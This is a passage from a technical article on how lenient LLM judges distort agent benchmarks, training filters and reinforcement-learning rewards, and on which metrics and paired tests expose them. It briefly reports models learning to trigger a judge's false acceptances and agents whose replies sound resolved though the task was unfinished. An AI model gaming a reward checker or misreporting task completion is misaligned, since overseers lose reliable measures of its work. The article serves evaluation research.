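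A majority vote did not help, with a specificity of only 19.2%. A minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges do, raised specificity to 30.9%, with a recall of 95.5%. Requiring fewer votes for a veto would catch more invalid feedback, but the gain would be limited because every judge missed more than a quarter of such feedback.

Their other method leaves the individual verdicts alone and corrects the overall success rate. If a judge has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, and a share *g* of the items are truly valid, the share it accepts is

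A = g × r + (1 − g) × f

Solving for *g* gives

g = (A − f) / (r − f)

The hypothetical judge from the first section accepted 54% of runs, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%. The formula gives a true success rate of (0.54 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.40. It doesn't identify which accepted runs failed, so it can't be used to remove them from a training set.

The correction also becomes more sensitive to errors in *A* as the judge gets closer to accepting every run. With a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 75%, an error of one percentage point in *A* shifts the estimate by almost five points. If the judge accepts every run, *r* − *f* is zero and the formula is undefined.

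Jain and colleagues reduced this problem by estimating the error rates of all 14 judges and the quality of all 14 feedback writers together, using human labels for some of the writers as a reference. With human labels for five writers, the method's largest error in estimating the share of valid feedback was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the minority veto. Without human labels, the method's largest error was 15.8 points.

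The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every writer. That is risky for agents, since a judge can become more lenient with a stronger solver, as GPT-4o did in the mathematics example. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that error rates measured on one agent do not generally carry over to another. It recommends correcting a success rate only if the labeled runs cover the agent being evaluated and the judge is informative, and otherwise reporting a set of possible values. It also recommends that people check a random sample of the new agent's runs.

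## What goes wrong when a lenient judge is put to use?

A lenient judge makes agents look better and more alike than they are. When developers use its verdicts to choose training examples or set rewards, some failures count as successes. When they use the verdicts to decide whether an agent needs feedback, an agent that has gone wrong often gets none.

### Benchmark scores

Suppose an agent succeeds on a share p of a benchmark's tasks, and the judge has recall r and false positive rate f. The formula from the previous section for the share of runs a judge accepts, pr + (1 − p)f, can then be rearranged as

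measured success rate = f + (r − f)p

An agent that fails every task scores f, the judge's false positive rate, and one that completes every task scores r, the judge's recall. If the judge has a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 90%, every agent scores between 90% and 98%. An agent that truly succeeds on 30% of tasks scores 92.4%, and one that succeeds on 50% scores 94.0%.

The judge's labels shrink a 20-point lead to 1.6 points. If each agent attempts 500 tasks, the standard error of that difference is also about 1.6 points, so the better agent would score lower about one time in six. With correct labels, the 20-point lead would be more than six standard errors and would almost never reverse. The error rates in this example are invented, but Qwen3-VL-235B did even worse on the hard runs in OSReward, where it accepted 97.7% of the successes and 97.5% of the failures.

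Lù and colleagues' WebArena results show that a judge's error rates can differ enough between agents to change their ranking. If r and f were the same for every agent, and r were larger than f, a better agent would always have a higher expected score, and the judge would rank agents correctly given enough tasks.

| Agent on WebArena | Success rate by experts | By GPT-4o judge | By the benchmark's scripts |
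|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts put the GPT-4o agent nine points ahead of the Qwen agent, but the judge reversed their order. The percentages imply 78 runs for each agent. The judge accepted 41 of the Qwen agent's runs, 15 more than had succeeded, and 39 of the GPT-4o agent's, six more than had succeeded. If the judge had made errors at its average WebArena rates for both agents, it would have ranked them correctly, with the Qwen agent at about 45% and the GPT-4o agent at about 51%. The judge was built on GPT-4o, so bias toward its own model can't explain the reversal.

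The scripts also ranked the Qwen agent above the GPT-4o agent, but they did so by rejecting good runs. This lowered the GPT-4o agent's success rate by almost 17 points and the Qwen agent's by only about four.

Over all five benchmarks, the judge ranked the four agents in the same order as the experts, but it put the GPT-4o agent's lead over the Qwen agent at 3.6 points, compared with the experts' 9.0. On WorkArena++, the judge was stricter than the experts with the GPT-4o agent, giving it a success rate of 11.5%, compared with their 18.4%.

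### Correcting a score

Jain and colleagues used a correction from epidemiology, (measured rate − f) / (r − f). Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many have a disease.

For the weaker agent above, the formula gives (0.924 − 0.90) / 0.08, or 30%, which is correct. But dividing by 0.08 also multiplies any error in the measured rate by 12.5. With 500 tasks, the standard error is about 1.2 points for the measured rate and about 15 points for the corrected rate, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 59%. A person could get an estimate about as precise by labeling ten runs picked at random.

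That calculation assumes that the developer knows r and f exactly. If f were actually 88% instead of 90%, the same correction would put the agent's success rate at 47.5%. If it were 92%, the correction would give 12.5%. With f set at 90%, any measured rate below 90% gives a negative success rate, which is impossible.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, show that this uncertainty matters even for a good test, using a rapid HIV test with a sensitivity (recall) of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% tested positive, and the correction lowered the estimated HIV prevalence to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that error came from uncertainty in the specificity, which was measured on only 32 people without HIV.

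When r equals f, as with a judge that accepts every run, the formula gives no answer. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a similar problem with agents that carry out transactions for a business. In one batch, the judge reported no failures. The paper concludes that without independent human checks, such a result puts no limit on the true failure rate.

Comparing two agents is harder still, because developers may measure the judge's error rates once and use them for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on two small models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large accepted one model's right answers only 9 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. For the other model, the gap was 38 points. When the same error rates were used for both models, one of the biology comparisons favored the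 less accurate model, and the confidence interval seemed to rule out a tie.

Fiedler found that another method, called PPI++, works better with weak judges. It takes the success rate in a sample of runs that people have labeled, then adjusts it according to whether the judge accepts a larger or smaller share of runs outside the sample than in it. The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets weaker, so a useless judge leaves the human estimate unchanged. But the method needs a labeled sample for each agent, which removes much of the saving from using a judge.

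### Training on accepted runs

When developers train an agent to imitate the runs a judge accepted, the share of failed runs in the training data is one minus the judge's precision. If 30% of runs succeed, a judge with a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 90% has a precision of 32%, so filtering only reduces the share of failures from 70% to 68%.

The GPT-4o judge on AgentRewardBench was much better than that, but about 30% of the runs it accepted were failures. Lù and colleagues warn that an agent trained on such runs would learn to do a substantial portion of its tasks wrongly, so they chose precision as their main measure and treated recall as a matter of efficiency. The benchmarks' scripts show that higher precision can come with lower recall. The counts use the earlier estimate of 295 successes among the 1,106 test runs.

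| Filter on AgentRewardBench | Good runs kept | Bad runs kept | Good runs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | 245 | 106 | 50 |
| Benchmarks' scripts | 165 | 32 | 130 |

A developer using the scripts would have to collect about 50% more runs to end up with the same number of good ones. But collecting more runs can make up for a strict filter, while with a lenient one it only adds good and bad examples in the same proportion. Extra runs don't help if the strict filter always rejects the same kind of success, such as correct answers written as full sentences, because the agent would never see that kind in training.

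Extreme strictness also wastes good runs. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,409 runs, 700 of which the benchmarks' scripts marked as successes. When GPT-5-mini saw only the last two screenshots, it had a precision of 87.0% but a recall of 2.9%, so it accepted about 20 good runs and three bad ones and rejected the other 680 or so successes. Gemini 3 Flash had slightly higher precision in the same set-up and accepted about 441 good runs.

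Some developers check only how often their judge agrees with people. *Weblica* (2026), a system for training web agents, used GPT-4o to select 51,700 runs for training and found that the judge agreed with human verdicts 88% of the time. That figure doesn't determine how many of the selected runs were failures. If half of all runs had succeeded, the share of failures among those selected could range from zero, if the judge's only errors were rejecting successes, to about 19%, or 10,000 runs, if its only errors were accepting failures.

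### Rewards in reinforcement learning

Many developers now train models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. The judge gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and the method converts it into an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes actions more likely if they come from runs with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. If the judge accepts every run, each reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero. The training log would show a perfect reward throughout, but the agent would learn nothing. Advantages are also zero when a judge rejects every run, but people would notice the low reward.

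A judge that accepts nearly every run wastes many groups in this way. If an agent completes a task 30% of the time and each group has eight independent attempts, a perfect judge would give all eight the same verdict in about 6% of groups. The judge with a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 90% would do so in about 53%.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how strong the remaining signal is. On average, the advantage of a successful run exceeds that of a failed one by

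(r − f) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example this is 0.08 / 0.265, or about 0.30, compared with 2.18 for a perfect judge. The signal is about a seventh as strong. Their model predicts that an agent still improves whenever r is larger than f, only more slowly. If r equals f, it drifts without improving, and if r is smaller than f, it gets worse. When they trained a small model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards, its accuracy changed direction where the theory predicted.

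In practice, slower learning often means a worse agent, because developers stop training at some point. The kind of error matters too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a comparison of two cases from the same Python experiments, both with r − f = 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

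*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) measured smaller amounts of error. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO and averaged the model's scores over six benchmarks.

| Errors added to the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.4 |
| 5% false rejections | 48.2 |
| 10% false rejections | 47.8 |
| 5% false acceptances | 47.6 |
| 10% false acceptances | 46.8 |

A 10% false acceptance rate lowered performance by 1.6 points, more than twice the loss from the same rate of false rejections. Both losses are modest, and some models tolerate far more random error, but the safe rate differs between models. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

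Most of these studies added errors at random, whereas a real judge tends to accept the same kind of failure every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested repeated errors of this kind on programming tasks. Zhang trained one copy of a small model with rewards based on the original tests, about three per task, which some wrong programs pass, and another with rewards based on about 105 newer tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the first copy scored only 0.20 points lower than the second.

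Zhang's results limit how much harm we should expect from lenient rewards. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs were truly wrong, and the others failed the newer tests for less serious reasons. The share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat during training. However, Zhang used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps, so larger models or longer training could give different results. Gupta and Joshi found the worst outcomes where a model could learn to trigger false acceptances. In some cases, this made its real performance stall or collapse, even though such errors were rare at first.

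Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, and Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained agents on long tasks with faulty judges. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* had reported such a study two months earlier. The study trained phone agents on AndroidWorld with four different sources of reward.

| Source of reward | Best success rate on the easier tasks |
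|---|---|
| Benchmark's scripts | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.9% |

GPT-5.2 and the Qwen model were equally accurate on AndroidWorld runs, but GPT-5.2's errors were mostly false rejections, while the Qwen model's were mostly false acceptances. The agent trained with GPT-5.2, the stricter judge, performed slightly better at its peak, but the two agents were level by the end of training. Training with the scripts beat training with any of the three judges by a much larger margin.

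Li and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a stricter judge, which gives up a little recall for more precision, improves the training signal once recall is high enough. Their judge, OS-Themis, splits a run into milestones, checks the screenshots before and after each one, and has another model look for missed requirements. Using it for rewards improved an agent's AndroidWorld results by 10.3%, and using it to select training runs improved results by 6.9%. These gains don't isolate the effect of strictness, because OS-Themis had both higher recall and higher precision than the simpler judges.

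### Feedback during a task

A judge can also check an agent's work before the agent finishes. Andrade and colleagues tested this on VisualWebArena with Gemini 2.5 Flash as both agent and judge. Whenever the agent tried to stop, the judge decided whether the task was complete. If it judged the task incomplete, it wrote feedback and the agent carried on. A judge that accepted every run would never give feedback, so the agent would do as well as it did alone.

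The researchers compared an ordinary judge, which had a recall of over 90%, with one that used their two-step method, in which the judge describes success before seeing the run. They ran similar tests with a desktop agent on OSWorld and with a robot arm that had to assemble a frame and hang a tool on it.

| Success rate | Agent alone | With ordinary judge | With two-step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
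| VisualWebArena | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| OSWorld | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| Robot arm | 24% | 16% | 32% |

On VisualWebArena, the ordinary judge approved flawed behavior in 30% of the tasks, so the agent wasn't prompted to correct it. The judge's high recall for successes was of little use, since an agent that has already succeeded doesn't need help.

The two-step judge wrongly rejected successful work in 7.4% of the tasks, but the agent usually took a few more steps and still succeeded. Only 0.8% of the tasks turned from success to failure, while accurate rejections led to improvement in 10% of the tasks. The main drawback was the extra computing. The agent and two-step judge together used 2.2 times as many tokens (units of text) as the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times with the ordinary judge.

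With the ordinary judge, the robot arm completed at least one of the task's two steps in 78% of attempts, up from 68% without a judge, but it completed both in 16%, down from 24%. Each condition had only 50 attempts, so the drop amounts to four attempts and may be chance.

Andrade and colleagues also let the VisualWebArena agent learn from earlier attempts. After each attempt, the judge gave a verdict, and the agent wrote notes on what to do differently, which it read before trying again. With the ordinary judge, the agent's success rate soon stopped rising. With the two-step judge, it rose by up to 10.4 points, and with the benchmark's scripts as the judge, by up to 21 points after three rounds. The scripts also determined the final success rate, so their verdicts always matched the benchmark's scoring.

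## Which scores expose a judge that accepts everything?

Specificity, the share of failed runs that a judge rejects, exposes an all-accept judge most directly, because such a judge scores 0 on any set that contains failures. Balanced accuracy, Youden's J and Cohen's kappa also expose it, because it scores no better on them than random guessing. Precision and F1 can be high for such a judge when most runs succeed, and negative predictive value can reach 100% for a judge that accepts 90% of failed runs.

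### Specificity and balanced accuracy

A judge that rejects every run has perfect specificity, so the score is only useful alongside recall. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2

Balanced accuracy is 50% for a judge that accepts every run, for one that rejects every run and, on average, for one that guesses. Ordinary accuracy has no such fixed reference point. On OSReward-Hard, a judge that rejects every run matches the best model's ordinary accuracy. The table uses results from Sun and colleagues, and its last column is calculated from their percentages.

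| Judge on OSReward-Hard | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 53.8% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 68.1% | 92% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36.2% | 54.1% | 100% |
| All-reject | 69.7% | 50% | 70% |
| All-accept | 30.3% | 50% | undefined |

Balanced accuracy also changes the order of the models. GPT-5.2 is more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it rejects most runs and most runs failed, but its balanced accuracy is 14 points lower.

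Balanced accuracy doesn't show which way a judge errs. GPT-5 scored 53.8% on the same runs, about the same as Qwen3-VL-8B. But GPT-5 accepted 43% of the successes and 35% of the failures, while Qwen3-VL-8B accepted all the successes and 92% of the failures.

Youden's J contains the same information on a different scale:

J = recall + specificity − 1 = recall − false positive rate

Earlier sections compared judges by the gap between their acceptance rates on successful and failed runs. This gap is 0 for a judge that accepts everything or rejects everything, and 1 for a perfect judge. A useless judge is easier to spot from a gap of 0 than from a balanced accuracy of 50%.

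Both scores weight recall and specificity equally, which may not suit the developer. The earlier estimates for AgentRewardBench give a J of 0.55 for the NNetNav judge and 0.52 for the benchmarks' own scripts. But almost half of the runs that the NNetNav judge accepted were failures, compared with 16% of those the scripts accepted. A developer choosing runs for an agent to imitate would probably prefer the scripts, despite their lower J.

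### Kappa and the Matthews coefficient

Cohen's kappa compares a judge's accuracy with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often a judge would match the gold labels if it accepted the same share of runs at random. If a judge accepts everything, its accuracy and its chance agreement both equal the base rate of success, so kappa is 0. Kappa is also 0 for a judge that rejects everything, because both then equal the share of failures.

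Kappa also depends on the base rate, so it can hide a change in how well a judge detects failures. Rosset and colleagues ran the WebVoyager benchmark's GPT-4o-based judge on about 590 runs from each of two agents. They used the Universal Verifier's verdicts as the gold labels. The last two rows below are calculated from their figures.

| WebVoyager's judge | Runs by Fara-7B | Runs by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
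| Base rate | 37.9% | 71.0% |
| Recall | 99% | 98% |
| Failures accepted | 60% | 72% |
| Accuracy | 63% | 78% |
| F1 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Youden's J | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The judge accepted a larger share of the GPT-5 agent's failures, yet its accuracy and F1 rose by 15 points or more because that agent succeeded more often. A judge that accepted everything would have had an F1 of 0.83 on the same runs. Kappa corrects for much of the effect of the higher success rate. The judge accepted 90.6% of the GPT-5 agent's runs, and 71.0% had succeeded, so chance agreement was 67%. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67), or 0.33. This removes the apparent improvement, but only J clearly shows that the judge got worse at separating successes from failures. The Universal Verifier itself rejects about 30% of the runs that people call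 successful, so some of the runs counted as failures here were probably successes.

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between verdicts and gold labels when both are written as 0 or 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews coefficient is 0 divided by 0 for a judge that accepts everything or rejects everything, and people usually report it as 0. For any judge better than guessing, it equals the geometric mean of J and (precision + negative predictive value − 1). It therefore gives some credit to a judge whose rejections are rare but reliable. On the full OSReward set, Qwen3-VL-30B has a kappa of 0.42, a J of 0.46 and a Matthews coefficient of 0.52. Nearly all of its errors are false acceptances, but none of these scores shows that.

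### Negative predictive value

Negative predictive value (NPV) is the counterpart of precision. It is the share of rejected runs that truly failed:

NPV = TN / (TN + FN)

On the full OSReward set, Qwen3-VL-30B rejected 269 runs, and 268 of them had failed. Its NPV is therefore 99.6%, although it accepted 311 of the 579 failures. NPV measures only how often the judge is right when it rejects a run, so a judge can score well by rejecting very few.

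The hard subset gives a more extreme case. Qwen3-VL-8B rejected only about 16 of the 284 runs, and all of them had failed. Its NPV was therefore 100%, 16 points higher than that of Claude Opus 4.8, which rejected 138 failures and 26 successes. If Qwen3-VL-8B had accepted those runs too, its NPV would have been undefined.

A judge that rejects everything has an NPV equal to the share of runs that failed, which is high on a hard benchmark. So a high NPV can come from a judge that accepts nearly everything or from one that rejects everything.

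### Bias and skewness

Andrade and colleagues use two scores that summarise the direction of a judge's errors. Each run gets a difference *d*, which is 1 for a false acceptance, −1 for a false rejection and 0 for a correct verdict. Bias is the average of these differences:

bias = (FP − FN) / N

Bias is the success rate the judge reports minus the true success rate, p. A judge that accepts every run has a bias of 1 − p, and one that rejects every run has a bias of −p.

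Bias shows the direction of the errors but can hide how many there are, because false acceptances and false rejections cancel out. With the two-step method, GPT-5 had a bias of only 2 percentage points, but 14% of its verdicts were wrong. The maximum bias also depends on the share of failures, which makes benchmarks difficult to compare. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer only "success" or "failure", its bias was 34 points on VisualWebArena and 30 on OSWorld. It accepted 64% of the failures on VisualWebArena but 39% on OSWorld, where failures were much more common.

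Their other score, distance skewness, compares every pair of differences:

skewness = 1 − Σ|dᵢ − dⱼ| / Σ|dᵢ + dⱼ|

If *a* is the share of all runs that are false acceptances and *b* the share that are false rejections, skewness simplifies to (a − b)² / (a + b − 2ab). Because the numerator is squared, skewness can't be negative. On OSWorld, where 22% of runs succeeded, a judge that rejected everything would have a bias of −0.22 and a skewness of +0.22. Andrade and colleagues read positive values of both scores as a sign of leniency. Their conclusion that the judges were lenient still holds, because every judge they tested had a positive bias, but skewness alone could not have supported it.

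The table summarises these scores and adds precision for comparison. Here r is recall, f is the false positive rate and p is the base rate.

| Score | Formula | All-accept | All-reject | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 1 − f | 0 | 1 | Rejected successes |
| Balanced accuracy | (r + 1 − f) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Direction of errors |
| Youden's J | r − f | 0 | 0 | Direction of errors |
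| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) | 0 | 0 | Direction of errors; effect of the base rate |
| Matthews coefficient | Correlation of verdicts and labels | Undefined, usually set to 0 | Undefined, usually set to 0 | Direction of errors; effect of the base rate |
| NPV | TN / (TN + FN) | Undefined | 1 − p | Accepted failures |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | p | Undefined | Rejected successes |
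| Bias | (FP − FN) / N | 1 − p | −p | Errors that cancel out |
| Skewness | (a − b)² / (a + b − 2ab) | 1 − p | p | Direction of errors; errors that cancel out |

### Benchmarks that put precision first

Lù and colleagues rank judges by precision because they want to keep failed runs out of training data. Precision suits that purpose, and it would expose a judge that accepts everything on their data, where only about 27% of runs succeeded.

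But precision favors a judge that accepts only a few obvious successes. *CUARewardBench* includes an example from 30 runs in the code editor VS Code, 14 of which succeeded. The counts follow from the published precision and NPV.

| Judge on VS Code runs | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-WSM-7B | 2 of 14 | 0 of 16 | 100% | 57% |
| GLM-4.5V, strict prompt | 11 of 14 | 3 of 16 | 79% | 81% |

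SE-WSM-7B looks perfect if precision is the only score, even though it missed 12 of the 14 successes. It also had 100% precision on tasks that involve several applications, where it accepted two of the 17 successes.

*CUARewardBench* reduces this problem by ranking precision and NPV jointly first. It argues that both labels need to be reliable because reinforcement learning uses rejected runs as well as accepted ones. It ranks recall and specificity second because a developer can replace wasted runs by collecting more, but collecting more doesn't correct wrong labels.

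Precision and NPV work well together on that benchmark because successes and failures are almost equally common. When the mix is uneven, a nearly useless judge can score high on both. Suppose 900 of 1,000 runs succeeded, and a judge rejects ten of the failures and accepts everything else. Its precision is 90.9% and its NPV is 100%, but its J is only 0.10 because it accepted 90 of the 100 failures.

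### Benchmarks that report both error rates

OSReward sorts its main table by accuracy but also reports recall, specificity and their average. These three figures expose a judge that accepts every run or rejects every run, whatever the base rate. They don't directly show what share of accepted runs failed, but readers can calculate this for their own agent with the precision formula from earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a precision of about 79% on the full set. If its error rates stayed the same for an agent that succeeds one time in ten, its precision would be about 35%. Readers can convert a published precision figure to a new base rate only if they also know the base rate of the test.

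Rosset and colleagues emphasise kappa and the false positive rate. They treat the verifier as one more annotator, so they can use kappa to compare its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. In one experiment, an AI agent rewrote the verifier's prompts to raise kappa, and the system undid any change that raised the false positive rate.

A judge that accepts everything would do badly under that rule because its false positive rate is 100%, as would one that rejects everything, because its kappa is 0. The rule protects recall only indirectly, since a revised judge can reject more successes and still pass if it catches enough extra failures. That suits developers who mainly want to avoid false acceptances.

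### AJ-Bench and F1

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks judges by F1. It has 516 runs on 155 tasks and tests whether judges do better when they can check the evidence themselves. The researchers replay an agent's actions to restore the final state of a desktop, file system or database, which the judge can inspect with tools. For search tasks, the judge can open web pages. The overall score is the unweighted average of F1 over seven subsets.

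*AJ-Bench* doesn't include the share of successes in its statistics, but it can be calculated from the precision and both error rates that an appendix reports for two models. Successes make up about 47% of the items in the broad search subset, 66% in the deep search subset, 45% of the file system runs and 47% of the database runs. They make up half of the runs in the three office subsets, which the researchers balanced, according to the benchmark's website.

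An all-accept judge has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of runs that succeeded. This F1 ranges from 62% to 80% across the subsets and averages 67.1%. Nine of the 13 judges without tools scored below that average, including GPT-5 at 61.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 66.8%. Their lower F1 doesn't mean that they were less useful than a judge that accepts everything. The table gives averages over the seven subsets for the two models in the appendix.

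| Judge on AJ-Bench | Recall | Failures accepted | F1 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no tools | 58% | 37% | 59.0% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5-mini, tools | 71% | 26% | 72.4% | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | 67% | 38% | 64.5% | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, tools | 85% | 34% | 77.3% | 0.50 |
| All-accept | 100% | 100% | 67.1% | 0 |

Without tools, both models could tell successes from failures to some extent, yet they scored lower on F1 than a judge that can't tell the two apart at all. With tools, both models gained about 13 points of F1. GPT-5-mini accepted more successes and fewer failures, while most of DeepSeek's gain came from accepting more successes. That difference would matter to a developer who wants to keep failures out of training data.

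F1 can also favor the worse of two judges. On the database runs without tools, DeepSeek accepted 89% of successes and 70% of failures, while GPT-5-mini accepted 74% of successes and 46% of failures. GPT-5-mini was better at separating successes from failures, with a J of 0.28 versus 0.19, but DeepSeek had a slightly higher F1, 66.3% versus 65.5%.

Shi and colleagues also found that judges with tools sometimes accept failures after finding the evidence against them. In one run, the agent had to find a paper and rename its file "answer.html" but never renamed anything. The judge looked for the file and wrote that the agent had not created it, yet the recorded verdict was a pass. The researchers suspect that the judge ran out of tokens or that the software misread its answer. In another run, the agent had to move every file with duplicate content into a folder but left one copy of each behind.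 The judge considered the correct reading of the task, then accepted the run because it found the agent's reading defensible.

### Rebuilding the two-by-two table

The table has four counts, so a reader needs at least four numbers to rebuild it. The most useful set is the number of successes, the number of failures, recall and the false positive rate:

TP = successes × recall

FN = successes − TP

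FP = failures × false positive rate

TN = failures − FP

The full OSReward set has 440 successful runs and 579 failed ones. Qwen3-VL-30B labels 99.8% of the successful runs and 53.7% of the failed runs as successes. That gives 439 true positives, 1 false negative, 311 false positives and 268 true negatives, and every other score in this section can be calculated from these counts.

Precision can replace the false positive rate as long as the judge accepted at least one success. Recall and specificity can't be recovered from balanced accuracy alone, because many pairs of them have the same average.

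Papers should also print the numbers of successes and failures, because readers can't always recover them from rounded scores. On the outside labels in the Universal Verifier test, WebJudge with GPT-5.2 had a recall of 71%, a specificity of 74% and an accuracy of 74%. If these figures were exact, no run could have succeeded, but about 18 of the 106 did.

If a judge can decline to give a verdict, readers also need to know how many successes and how many failures it left undecided. The unanimous panel in *CUARewardBench* accepted nine of the 133 failures, or 6.8%, and gave no verdict on another 40. Readers who saw only its published specificity of 63.2% would normally conclude that it had accepted 36.8% of failures.

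## How should a test of judges be built?

Even the right score can mislead if the test set contains few failures. If those failures are all obvious, a judge that would accept most subtle failures can still score well. Testers also need reliable labels and need to check both the runs the judge accepted and those it rejected. The most direct test pairs each failed run with a closely matched successful one and checks whether the judge treats them differently.

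### Paired runs

Mohammadi built *trajectory-judge* around such pairs. An agent at a simulated customer-support desk handles refund requests. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, refund the exact amount or escalate the case, and then reply. A script does all this correctly every time. To make a faulty run, a program changes one step of a correct run and replays it in the simulator. The test has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. Nobody has to label them, because the change made to each faulty run is already known.

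The judges look for faults, so flagging a run means rejecting it. Their verdicts give this score:

paired difference = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

This is Youden's J for matched runs, so a judge that gives every run the same verdict scores 0. The paired differences below use the 251 faulty runs whose originals were among the 100 correct runs.

| Judge | What it read | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Paired difference |
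|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Every step | 99.0% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Request and reply only | 61.3% | 33% | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Every step | 85.7% | 0% | 0.83 |

The Llama judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, and its F1 was no better than that of a judge that flags every run. Yet in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, it also identified the step with the fault. A judge may therefore be able to locate faults even when its verdicts don't help distinguish faulty runs from sound ones.

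Four of the six kinds of fault leave the reply unchanged. For those, the judge that read only the request and reply received the same text as for the correct original, so it could not detect the fault. It still flagged 34% of the runs with two of these kinds, 74% with the third and 76% with the fourth. It flagged the originals just as often, so its paired difference on these faults was 0, although recall alone would suggest that it had caught many of them.

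This judge's recall depended on where the program had planted the faults. The judge flagged 23 of 34 correct refunds but none of 50 correct escalations in three other scenarios, and the two kinds of fault with the highest recall occurred only in refund cases. When Mohammadi ran the same model and prompt on newer software, recall on the four kinds of fault fell to 20–26%, and the paired difference stayed at 0.

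Pairing can also correct a comparison of recall with false alarms. For the reply-only judge, recall exceeds the false-alarm rate by 28 points in the table, but by only 16 in the paired comparison. The faulty runs included more refund cases than the correct ones, and this judge often flagged refunds whether or not they had a fault.

The Qwen judge that checked every step flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged. When it saw the same steps but was told to judge only the reply, it flagged 69% of them. Neither version flagged any correct runs, so detection depended on the judge's instructions as well as the evidence it saw.

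*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, August 2026) uses a similar score for judges that review an agent's actions before they take effect. According to Mohammadi, the paper pairs each faulty case with a matching clean one, and the score is the share of faults caught minus the share of clean cases wrongly rejected.

### Planted faults and real ones

Faults planted to test a judge may not resemble the mistakes an agent makes on its own. Software engineers debate the same issue in mutation testing, where they plant bugs in a program to see whether its tests find them.

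Mohammadi checked this by having Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 refund requests itself. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The judge that checks every step caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops, but only 6 of these 13 real ones. In the planted version, the agent always tells the customer it is still looking into the request. In the seven real cases the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and written a reply that sounded like a resolution. The planted faults were easier to catch than the agent's own false successes, though 13 runs is a small sample and the same model was both agent and judge.

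Real successes also differ from scripted ones. The judge flagged 4 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, each time after the agent had repeated a call. Some of these runs may contain real faults, because the checker can't detect every kind.

A test may also have many planted faults but little variety among them. One kind of fault adds an invented promise to the agent's reply, but the 50 runs with this fault use only four different sentences. The step-checking judge caught the promise of a voucher in all 8 runs that used it, but caught the other three promises only once in 42 runs. Adding more runs with the same four sentences would reveal little about how the judge handles invented promises in general.

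A paired test is therefore better at ruling judges out than at approving them. If a judge's paired difference is close to 0 on faults it can see, developers have good reason not to use it. A high score on planted faults doesn't show how the judge would handle real ones.

### Failures that look like successes

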